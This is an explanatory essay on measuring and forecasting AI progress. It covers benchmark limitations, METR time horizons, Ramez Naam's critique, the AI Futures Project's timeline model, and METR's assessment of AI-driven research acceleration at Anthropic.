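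The missing statistics matter when scores are close. If one model scores 80% on a 200-question test and another scores 83%, the uncertainty in that three-point gap is about four points either way, so the ranking could easily reverse on a new set of questions. Statistical tests cannot make up for a missing definition of the ability being tested. A set of school mathematics problems labelled "reasoning" also measures reading and arithmetic, so a model's score could rise because it improved at either one, even if its reasoning did not improve.

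Most benchmarks also leave out much of what makes work difficult. For example, Lee points out that workplace tasks depend on other tasks and other people, that it may be unclear what needs doing, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up, but warns that tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have seen the same speed-up.

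### Would anyone accept the work?

METR asked maintainers of open-source projects whether they would accept AI-written code that had passed the SWE-bench tests. They rejected about half of it, mostly because it was poor quality or ignored the project's conventions (*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*, 2026). If that held generally, a model that passed the tests on 80% of the problems would produce acceptable code for about 40%. Maintainers also reject some human code, so the model's shortfall against a human programmer is probably smaller. Some correct fixes also fail the tests, so the benchmark can err in both directions.

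METR acknowledges that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* scored METR's tasks for "messiness", using features such as having to compete with others or make efficient use of a limited resource. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that no model then available succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result. It would have been a better guide to what agents could do in an office in early 2025. But the paper also found that models were improving at messy tasks about as fast as at tidy ones, and most forecasters use the graph for its rate of improvement.

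Models get low scores on more realistic tests. GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released on 2 November 2026, covers eleven fields and gives a model up to eight hours by default for each assignment. In one assignment, a simulated private equity purchase of a majority stake in a snack company, the model has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model completed 12% of the work overall and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. OpenAI's GDPval, an older test of professional work, puts all the necessary details in the prompt, so it doesn't test whether a model can find them.

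The 12% needs careful interpretation because Under30CEO gives no score for human professionals under the same time limit, and some of them would surely fail too. SemiAnalysis also says that safety filters lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. These lower scores matter to customers, but they reflect what a company allows its model to do rather than a lack of ability.

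The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already done for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. When Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released the index in October 2025, the best agent passed on only 2.5% of the projects. Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Astra came later, so the figure is a baseline for measuring progress rather than a description of current systems.

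### Naam's argument

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer and investor Ramez Naam argues that the time-horizon graphs badly overstate what AI can do in practice and how fast it is improving. He draws on the largest body of evidence about real work, which comes from inside the AI companies.

He relies on three sets of figures. In September 2026, OpenAI published coding agents' monthly success rates from January to July on tasks its researchers gave them, grouped by how long each task would take a person. Google DeepMind released a similar chart, for a single period, with its Gemini Argon model. In November, OpenAI published an update with a revised method and data up to October.

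Naam uses these to calculate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. The result is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusts the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools.

He compares these figures with what the benchmarks predict. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Extending that pattern to the newest models gives a horizon of about nine hours for OpenAI's model, 33 times what he finds, and about six hours for Google's, 41 times what he finds. He says the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100. He also claims that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either projection.

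Naam argues that automatically graded tasks are not representative of work in general, or even of work in computer science. He doesn't accuse METR of measuring badly.

### How much of the gap is real?

Some of the gap comes from differences in who is timed to set a task's length. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and someone who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's figures reflect how long its own researchers would take, a 16-minute task might take someone new to the project as long as 2 hours 40 minutes. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. Astra should be ahead of that model, so a gap remains, but it may be closer to threefold than 33-fold. Naam reasonably replies that a tenfold adjustment isn't enough to close the gap.

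The 80% threshold also makes the result very sensitive to requests that no agent could satisfy. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour, but 15% of the requests it receives are impossible because they are too vague or a tool is broken. To succeed at 80% of all requests, it must succeed at 94% of the possible ones, which it can do only for tasks of up to about 15 minutes. The impossible requests therefore cut its 80% horizon by three quarters, but cut its 50% horizon by less than a third, to 2 hours 48 minutes. Naam corrects for this and says his conclusions still hold, but his 16-minute figure depends heavily on how many requests he assumes were impossible.

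His claim about growth is more doubtful, because it holds for horizons at 80% success but apparently not at 50% success. OpenAI reports that success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The table shows the horizons from a METR-style curve drawn through each month's two success rates, with the tasks placed at the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale.

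| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The length of real research tasks that agents can complete with a 50% success rate has been growing almost as fast as on METR's tasks, where it doubles about every four months. At an 80% success rate, that length has barely grown. The 80% figures are rough because they lie far below the shortest tasks in the calculation, and they match Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, since he adjusted his data. Still, the pattern makes sense if agents are learning to do longer tasks while a persistent share of requests of every length still fails.

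Agents' success depends on the kind of work as well as its length, so a single time horizon for "research" averages over tasks with very different success rates. Between August and October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis and 43% of work on research infrastructure, according to TechRadar. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that they handled 72% of technical questions but only 29% of jobs that involved building environments to train or test models.

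### The tasks people hand over

Success rates on real work are harder to compare over time than benchmark scores, because the tasks people assign change along with the system. Suppose that in March agents succeed at 60% of routine three-hour tasks and 10% of unfamiliar ones, and researchers give them nine routine tasks for every unfamiliar one. The overall success rate is 55%. By October the agents succeed at 80% of the routine tasks and 30% of the unfamiliar ones, but researchers have become more ambitious and assign equal numbers of each. The overall rate is still 55%, even though the success rate on each type of task has risen by 20 percentage points.

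OpenAI said in September that its researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks to agents, which would make the agents' progress look slower than it was. But people also learn what agents are bad at and stop asking for it, which makes progress look faster. The company warned in November that part of the rise in success might come from changes in what researchers chose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). So it isn't known whether the rise overstates or understates the agents' progress. OpenAI could find out by keeping a few hundred of March's requests and giving them to each new model.

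An AI classifier also labeled which tasks in the September data had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with unclear outcomes. If unclear outcomes are more common in messy work, the remaining sample underrepresents such work.

In its November report, METR tries to narrow the gap by making the tests more realistic. It estimates that Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about one working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. These figures fit quite well with the benchmark-based projections that Naam criticises. But in the same report, models did poorly when the work called for judgement. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of benchmark claims, told MIT Technology Review that this didn't surprise him and that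 he welcomed the more creative tests, according to Newsroom America. On this evidence, METR and Naam disagree less than the title of his article suggests.

Other evidence suggests that agents are more useful than a 16-minute horizon implies. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that 80% of the acceleration came from staff using AI in their research. In a survey at OpenAI, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months to keep their coding agents. These findings are compatible with Naam's, because an agent that needs checking every 20 minutes can still save a lot of time if one person runs several at once.

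The Anthropic result can't settle whether benchmarks predict real work, though. METR measured the company's progress with an index of benchmarks, and acknowledges that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. In the OpenAI survey, respondents were answering a hypothetical question about losing colleagues.

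Naam is therefore right that agents are less capable at real work than their benchmark scores suggest. An agent with a week-long horizon on METR's tasks can't necessarily replace a colleague for a week, and at 80% reliability the difference between benchmark and real-world horizons could well be tenfold or more. The evidence that real-world progress is slow is much weaker.

### Checking a claim about ability

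People often say that "AI cannot plan" or that it "can do research", and these claims are hard to dispute because they are so vague. Agents can solve formal planning puzzles about as well as specialised software, but METR found no use for any of the evaluations that agents designed. Either result could support or refute "AI cannot plan", depending on what the speaker meant.

Checking such a claim requires specifying the task, the people to compare with, the harness, the success rate and the model's date, and writing down before the test what result would refute the claim. The table does this for two examples. The first turns Marcus's film example into a sceptical claim. He gave the film as something that METR's graph doesn't show AI can do. The second is OpenAI's announcement on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern" able to carry out well-defined research tasks under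 human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

| | "AI can't follow a new film" | "OpenAI has a research intern" |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer questions about the plots of 30 unreleased two-hour films | Complete 50 well-defined research tasks, chosen before anyone tries them |
| Human comparison | Adults who have watched each film once | Researchers on the same team, who took two to four days per task |
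| Harness | Picture and sound, the developer's usual tools, no scripts or reviews | OpenAI's internal agents, with at most an hour of human direction per task |
| Success rate | Share of answers that graders accept without knowing who wrote them | Share of results that other researchers accept without redoing them |
| Model date | Best public model on the day of the test | The model OpenAI was using on 6 September 2026 |
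| What would refute it | The model does at least as well as the median viewer | The agent completes fewer than half |

If the films are unreleased, the model can't have read about their plots in training. Marcus was talking about Mythos Preview, so a good result from a newer model would show that his claim is out of date, not that he was wrong in May. METR's time horizons come from software tasks, so they can't confirm or refute his claim.

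OpenAI's published data partly tests the intern. By October its agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own, and they would presumably do worse on tasks of several days, so an intern that had to work unaided would probably fail. But OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in its September data needed at least one intervention. The result would depend on how much an hour of direction helped. OpenAI set no limit on the help and gave no success rate for tasks lasting days, so a single success would be enough to make its claim true.

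## How do trend models arrive at a date?

Trend models take something that has grown steadily, such as the length of task an AI system can complete, and calculate when it will reach a chosen level. The simplest models need only a starting point, a target and a doubling time. More elaborate models also account for AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. In November 2026, evidence of such a speed-up at Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to expect that an AI able to take over AI research would arrive in 2027.

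### Extrapolating by hand

METR's measurement of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 gave a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. To find when the horizon will reach some longer task, multiply the doubling time by the number of doublings needed:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target length / starting length)

Going from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, and going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7. The table uses doubling times of four months, which is close to the recent rate, and seven months, which was METR's original estimate.

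| Target | Doublings needed | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-month task | 3.4 | 14 months (May 2027) | 24 months (March 2028) |
| One-year task | 7.0 | 28 months (July 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) |

Choosing the one-year task over the one-month task delays the date by 14 months at the faster rate and 25 months at the slower one. Choosing the slower rate delays it by 10 months for the one-month task and 21 months for the one-year task. The starting horizon matters much less, because it would have to be wrong by a factor of 12 to shift the date as much as the choice of task does. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 32 hours, every date in the table would be one doubling earlier, which is four months at the faster rate and seven at the slower one.

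The date also depends on how reliable the system must be. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was only 3 hours 6 minutes, so doing the same tasks with 80% reliability would take another 2.4 doublings, or roughly 9 to 17 months.

The four-month rate has fit reasonably well since March. Starting from 16 hours, doubling every four months gives about 45 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra, while doubling every seven months gives only 29. In November, METR estimated about one working week for Astra and other recent models. But 16 hours was a minimum, so some of the apparent growth may be due to a starting figure that was too low.

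*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis written after METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, estimates that growth has risen from threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, because companies cannot keep increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning as quickly as they have been. A company that uses 1% of its computing power this way can increase the amount tenfold twice by taking power from other work, but after that it needs more chips. If the doubling time returned to seven months at the start of 2027, models would reach the one-year task in about autumn 2029.

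Someone has to decide what length of task an AGI should be able to complete, because none of these calculations shows it. That decision can easily move the date by more than a year.

### What the AI Futures model adds

Earlier forecasters compared computers with the human brain. In 1988, Hans Moravec used an estimate of the brain's operations per second to predict that AGI would arrive in 2010. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra estimated the computing power needed to train AGI and gave a median arrival date of 2050. The AI Futures Project thinks benchmarks now provide better evidence. Its model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), starts from METR's time horizons but allows their doubling rate to change.

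The model measures progress in *effective compute*, the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of its software. If better algorithms let a company reach the same ability with half the computing power, its effective compute doubles without any new chips. The forecasters choose a time horizon they think an Automated Coder would need, estimate how much effective compute a system needs to reach it, and project when a company will have that much.

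Suppose effective compute has been growing tenfold a year and the 80% horizon has doubled three times a year. Going from Mythos Preview's 3 hours 6 minutes to one working year requires 9.3 doublings, and therefore about 1,300 times as much effective compute. At the current growth rate, that takes 3.1 years. If shortages of chips, money or electricity cut the growth to fivefold a year, it takes 4.4 years. Extrapolating the horizon by date alone can't account for such a slowdown.

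The model also allows each doubling of the horizon to take less time than the last. The argument is that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the curve must at some point rise sharply. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last, seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28, and infinitely many take 40 months. Whether and how soon the curve bends this way is one of the main disagreements among people who use these trends.

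Once coding is automatic, the model's next stage depends on AI's research judgement, which the project calls research taste. Fast coding helps researchers run more experiments, up to the limit of their computing power, and better taste helps them learn more from each one. The model estimates how good AI's taste will be when the Automated Coder arrives and how quickly it will improve after that. The Superhuman AI Researcher arrives when AI matches the best human researcher.

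Then the AI improves itself, and its progress accelerates if research speeds up faster than it gets harder. Suppose each doubling of the AI's ability doubles the speed of research, but the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much effort because the easy ideas have been used. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 9 and the third just under 7. If each doubling instead takes 2.5 times as much effort as the last, the second takes 15 months and the third nearly 19. The model's simulations range from superintelligence within months to self-improvement that stalls until companies get more computing power.

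Only some of the model's settings come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. The forecasters also adjust the results by hand. In December 2025 the model gave Eli Lifland, who leads much of this work, a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. The project had already changed how it models AI speeding up research, which made its forecast for automated coding three to five years later than its previous model's. That change moved the forecast more than any new evidence had.

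### A year of revisions

The table gives the medians from Lifland and from Daniel Kokotajlo, who usually expects AI to advance faster. The milestone changes halfway down the table. A Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to build than an Automated Coder, so the move to 2027 is larger than it looks from the dates alone.

| Revision | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
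| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | New model, with less help from AI before coding is automatic |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | By the end of 2028 | About 2030 | New methods; dates slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

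In April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered this to one year. In a plain extrapolation from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of a little over an hour, his two changes would move the date about two years earlier, but his median moved by about a year and a half. The update gives Lifland's earlier median as early 2032, a few months before the date in the December post.

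By August the forecasters were less happy with time horizons as a guide. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that it isn't clear which horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder. They now prefer *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the amount above 1. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, and the doubling time at five months. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and gives a date of about May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, adjusted for an unusually strong model, implied a doubling time of 3.5 months, which gives about November 2027.

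The forecasters also extrapolated revenue. The leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which was then rising by about 15 points a year. Kokotajlo became more confident because his three methods gave nearly the same date, though he had chosen the settings for all of them.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided the evidence that changed the forecasts in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The material METR could examine included test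 scores of unreleased models, staff numbers, computing power, and records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become, according to extracts quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. It found that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) gives the rates as about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 after. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

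The interval doesn't include every source of doubt. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR sees two possible explanations for this drop: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making 1.9 too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.9 could be the better figure. Overall, METR thinks the pace has probably about doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

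Much of the evidence comes from systems the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. People who see only released models could reasonably conclude that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed. Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's is higher because it includes newer models.

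METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the pace is 1.4 times the old one, the same calculation gives about 1.3.

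Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions and accepts that the redactions make them harder to verify, but says publishing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. That is a fair reason for secrecy, but it leaves readers largely having to trust METR on the 80%, the most important number for these forecasts.

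Trust in Anthropic's own account matters less because METR disagreed with it. METR thought the company's public risk report in August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

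### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Doubling overall progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than twofold. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

Cotra starts from the fact that software accounts for only part of progress, and training compute for the rest. If training compute normally supplies a third of progress and keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve 2.5 times as fast for the total to double. If it supplies half, software has to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it are uncertain.

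Researchers' labour is, in turn, only part of what improves software, because they need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a standard economic formula in which labour and experiments matter equally:

speed of software progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She roughly estimates that ten times as much labour is needed, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passes.

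Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers those polls very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and a gain for each employee doesn't produce an equal gain for the company. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI had tripled their speed, but the median estimates of how much it had multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2.

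Other estimates of the speed-up are lower or disputed. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued in July that if Anthropic's staff were producing eight times as much code of the same quality, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written before METR's assessment, takes a fourfold speed-up to mean that the company gains as much from AI as it would if every technical employee did four hours' work in each hour. Its author thought this very unlikely, but would expect powerful AI much sooner if it were true.

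Cotra's formula also creates a problem for people who think experiments are the main bottleneck. If labour accounts for a third of software progress instead of half, AI would have to multiply labour by between 8 and 27 to have the same effect. The more someone thinks experiments matter, the harder it is for them to accept METR's guess that AI caused most of the acceleration, so they should doubt the measurement as well as the extrapolation.

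### The November forecasts

Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. A simple calculation shows how that could happen. Anthropic made two years' worth of progress in the 12 months to October 2026, twice the old pace. If every further two years' worth doubled the pace again, the next would take six months, the one after that three months, then six weeks, and the infinite series would finish by October 2027. If each two years' worth raised the pace by only a quarter, the series would take four years. If the pace stayed at twice the old rate, each two years' worth would still take a year. METR's data cover too short a period to distinguish reliably between these cases.

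Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) tried several methods in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They published five days after METR did and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Growth in the automation of Anthropic's research | Late 2027 |
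| Growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improvement | Sometime in 2027, if software alone can sustain the loop |
| The AI Futures model, restricted to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The straight-line forecast assumes only that progress continues at its recent rate, so it should appeal more to people who doubt that the acceleration will compound. Several of the other methods also leave out any further speed-up from automation. But most of the methods depend on figures from Anthropic, including self-reports by its staff, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent forecasts would be.

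The forecasters got the February date by keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate for November and looking at when those reached the milestone. Few simulations matched, because in August even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the date moved later.

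When a measurement is surprising, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. If the 4% was a fair estimate, and an assessment like METR's would mistakenly find a speed-up this large one time in ten, the chance that the speed-up is real is only about 30%. But the 4% may have been much too low. thezvi points out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks before METR's report, and the forecasters treat the result mainly as evidence that their model was wrong.

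Even so, Lifland moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027, and the project gives Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks many people who greatly revised their forecasts had ignored what the companies were already saying.

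Those revisions show how heavily the date depends on one number. If the all-developer estimate is right and AI is speeding up progress by about 1.3 times, the observation is much less surprising and gives much less reason to abandon 2030 as the forecast date.

### Has progress really sped up?

METR acknowledges that it may have overestimated the acceleration, because AECI consists mostly of tasks with answers a computer can check. But METR also says that the index has sometimes understated growth in AI's effects on the real world, so it could instead have underestimated the acceleration. Naam, who argues that agents succeed far less often at companies' real work than on benchmarks, would expect the index to exaggerate.

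The baseline may also be too low. METR gives reasons why Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. If the company's normal rate was 20 points a year instead of 15, 29 points a year is an acceleration of 1.45 times, close to the figure METR got by including all developers.

Time horizons offer a rough check on these rates. The 80% time horizon doubles with every five ECI points, so a gain of 15 points a year corresponds to a doubling every four months, which is about what METR has seen. If a point on Anthropic's index means the same, 29 points a year should bring a doubling every two months. Nobody has yet published a time-horizon trend that fast, and METR's November estimate for recent models was 3.6 months. The internal models may be improving faster than the released ones, or the benchmark gains may not carry over fully to longer tasks.

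In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had sped up across the industry. It fitted eight kinds of curve, including a straight line, to the early part of each data series and checked which best predicted the later part. Progress had sped up on three of its four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index). The best fit was usually a pair of straight lines, the second two to three times as steep as the first and starting in 2024, when models that reason before answering appeared.

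A new training method can therefore produce a large acceleration without AI doing any of the research. Some of the speed-up since October 2025 could have a similar cause, and METR thinks that factors other than AI played a large part at first. Epoch's test can't settle this because it predates most of the models on which METR's estimate depends. Several accelerating curves also fitted the individual measures well, so the data couldn't show exactly how quickly progress was accelerating.

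The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of machine-learning problems that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers haven't trained their models for such restricted conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could easily have gone undetected.

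### What could limit the loop?

METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress within 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic provided more information. The redactions cover much of that analysis too.

Cotra's formula puts no upper limit on how much extra labour can speed up software progress. With the same computing power, a hundred times as much labour would make progress ten times as fast, and ten thousand times as much would make it a hundred times as fast. That seems unlikely to hold for long. If every promising idea needs a large experiment, AI researchers will eventually produce ideas faster than the company can test them, and further labour will add almost nothing.

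Better research taste could postpone that point, since a researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them. This is why taste matters so much in the AI Futures model. In the November simulations that match METR's estimate, AI's taste in September 2026 was typically already equal to a median researcher's. This is a model result rather than a measurement, and the 2027 date depends heavily on it. If AI's taste is actually much worse, the date would be later.

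A company also has to train a new system before it can benefit from better algorithms. The August version of the model included this delay, which made the very fastest outcomes less likely. If a training run takes two months, a company can't go through more than six full generations in a year, even if its AI has the ideas instantly. Smaller improvements to an existing system could come faster.

The project models data less carefully. Its original model assumed that progress in data would keep pace with progress in algorithms. Lifland thought that modelling data properly would move the date somewhat later, especially if AI-written text and practice problems turned out to be a poor substitute for human data.

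### If companies or governments slow down

Since August, the AI Futures Project has based its forecasts on the assumption that companies develop AI as fast as they technically can. To estimate what will actually happen, a reader also has to allow for a slowdown. If a Superhuman AI Researcher has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 at full speed, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown large enough to prevent that, the overall chance falls to 45% without any change in what AI can do.

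The length of the delay depends on what the slowdown restricts. Suppose that on 1 January 2027 the milestone is nine months away at full speed. A complete six-month halt would move it from October 2027 to April 2028, and halving the speed of progress would move it to July 2028. If a pause covers only large training runs, researchers can keep collecting ideas and chips, so they recover some of the lost time when training resumes.

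In Cotra's formula, halving the computing power available for experiments slows software progress by only 29%, because progress also depends on labour. If AI continues to multiply the researchers' labour, software could still improve faster than before the cut. A limit that also covered training runs would have a larger effect, since training compute contributes to progress directly.

Who takes part in a slowdown matters as much as its rules. If the leading company stops for six months and a competitor is four months behind, the pause delays progress by at most about four months. In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. METR's work at Anthropic continued for nearly seven weeks after his call, and METR still put the company's pace in October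 at about twice the old rate.

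## How accurate have past forecasts been?

For most of the history of AI, people who predicted when machines would match humans expected it too soon. Since 2022, forecasters answering questions about the near future, such as how well AI will score on a test next year, have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it. Most of the dates now predicted for AGI are still in the future, so these two sets of past forecasts are the main evidence of how well anyone can forecast AI.

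### The long record

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. By 1985 they could do very little of it. He and Allen Newell had made more specific predictions in 1958, including that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an old problem in algebra, in 1996. Both achievements took about four times as long as predicted. Multiplying the 20 years in Simon's 1965 forecast by four gives 2045, which happens to be close to what many researchers now predict.

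In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala started with 257 predictions about AI, selected the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, and reduced each to a single year. More than a third of these put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. That is soon enough to interest an audience, but far enough away that the forecaster will probably never have to answer for it. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, and that predictions that had already failed resembled those whose dates had not yet passed.

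The finding about experts was a mistake. AI Impacts pointed out in 2016 that the published data didn't divide people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, and had read "expert authority" as meaning that the person was an expert. They agreed that this was an error. AI Impacts sorted the predictors by field and found that AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, as they did in the surveys.

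The cluster at 15 to 25 years has a different weakness, because the collection contains only predictions that people chose to make in public. A researcher who thinks human-level AI is 150 years away rarely writes an article saying so. The AI Impacts surveys asked researchers for estimates regardless of whether they had a prediction to announce. In those surveys, the estimated time until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years to 18, so the researchers weren't simply naming a year about two decades away each time.

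### Scoring a probability

The usual way to grade forecasts of yes-or-no events is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For one forecast it is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

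In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says he gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027. If this year's proofs count, his Brier score is (0.07 − 1)² = 0.86, close to the worst possible score of 1. If no such proof had appeared by the deadline, he would have scored 0.005, which is nearly perfect. A single question is therefore weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, since an event with a 7% chance should happen about one time in 14.

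The score also rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance can expect to score 0.21 on average by saying 30%, and a worse 0.25 by saying either 10% or 50%.

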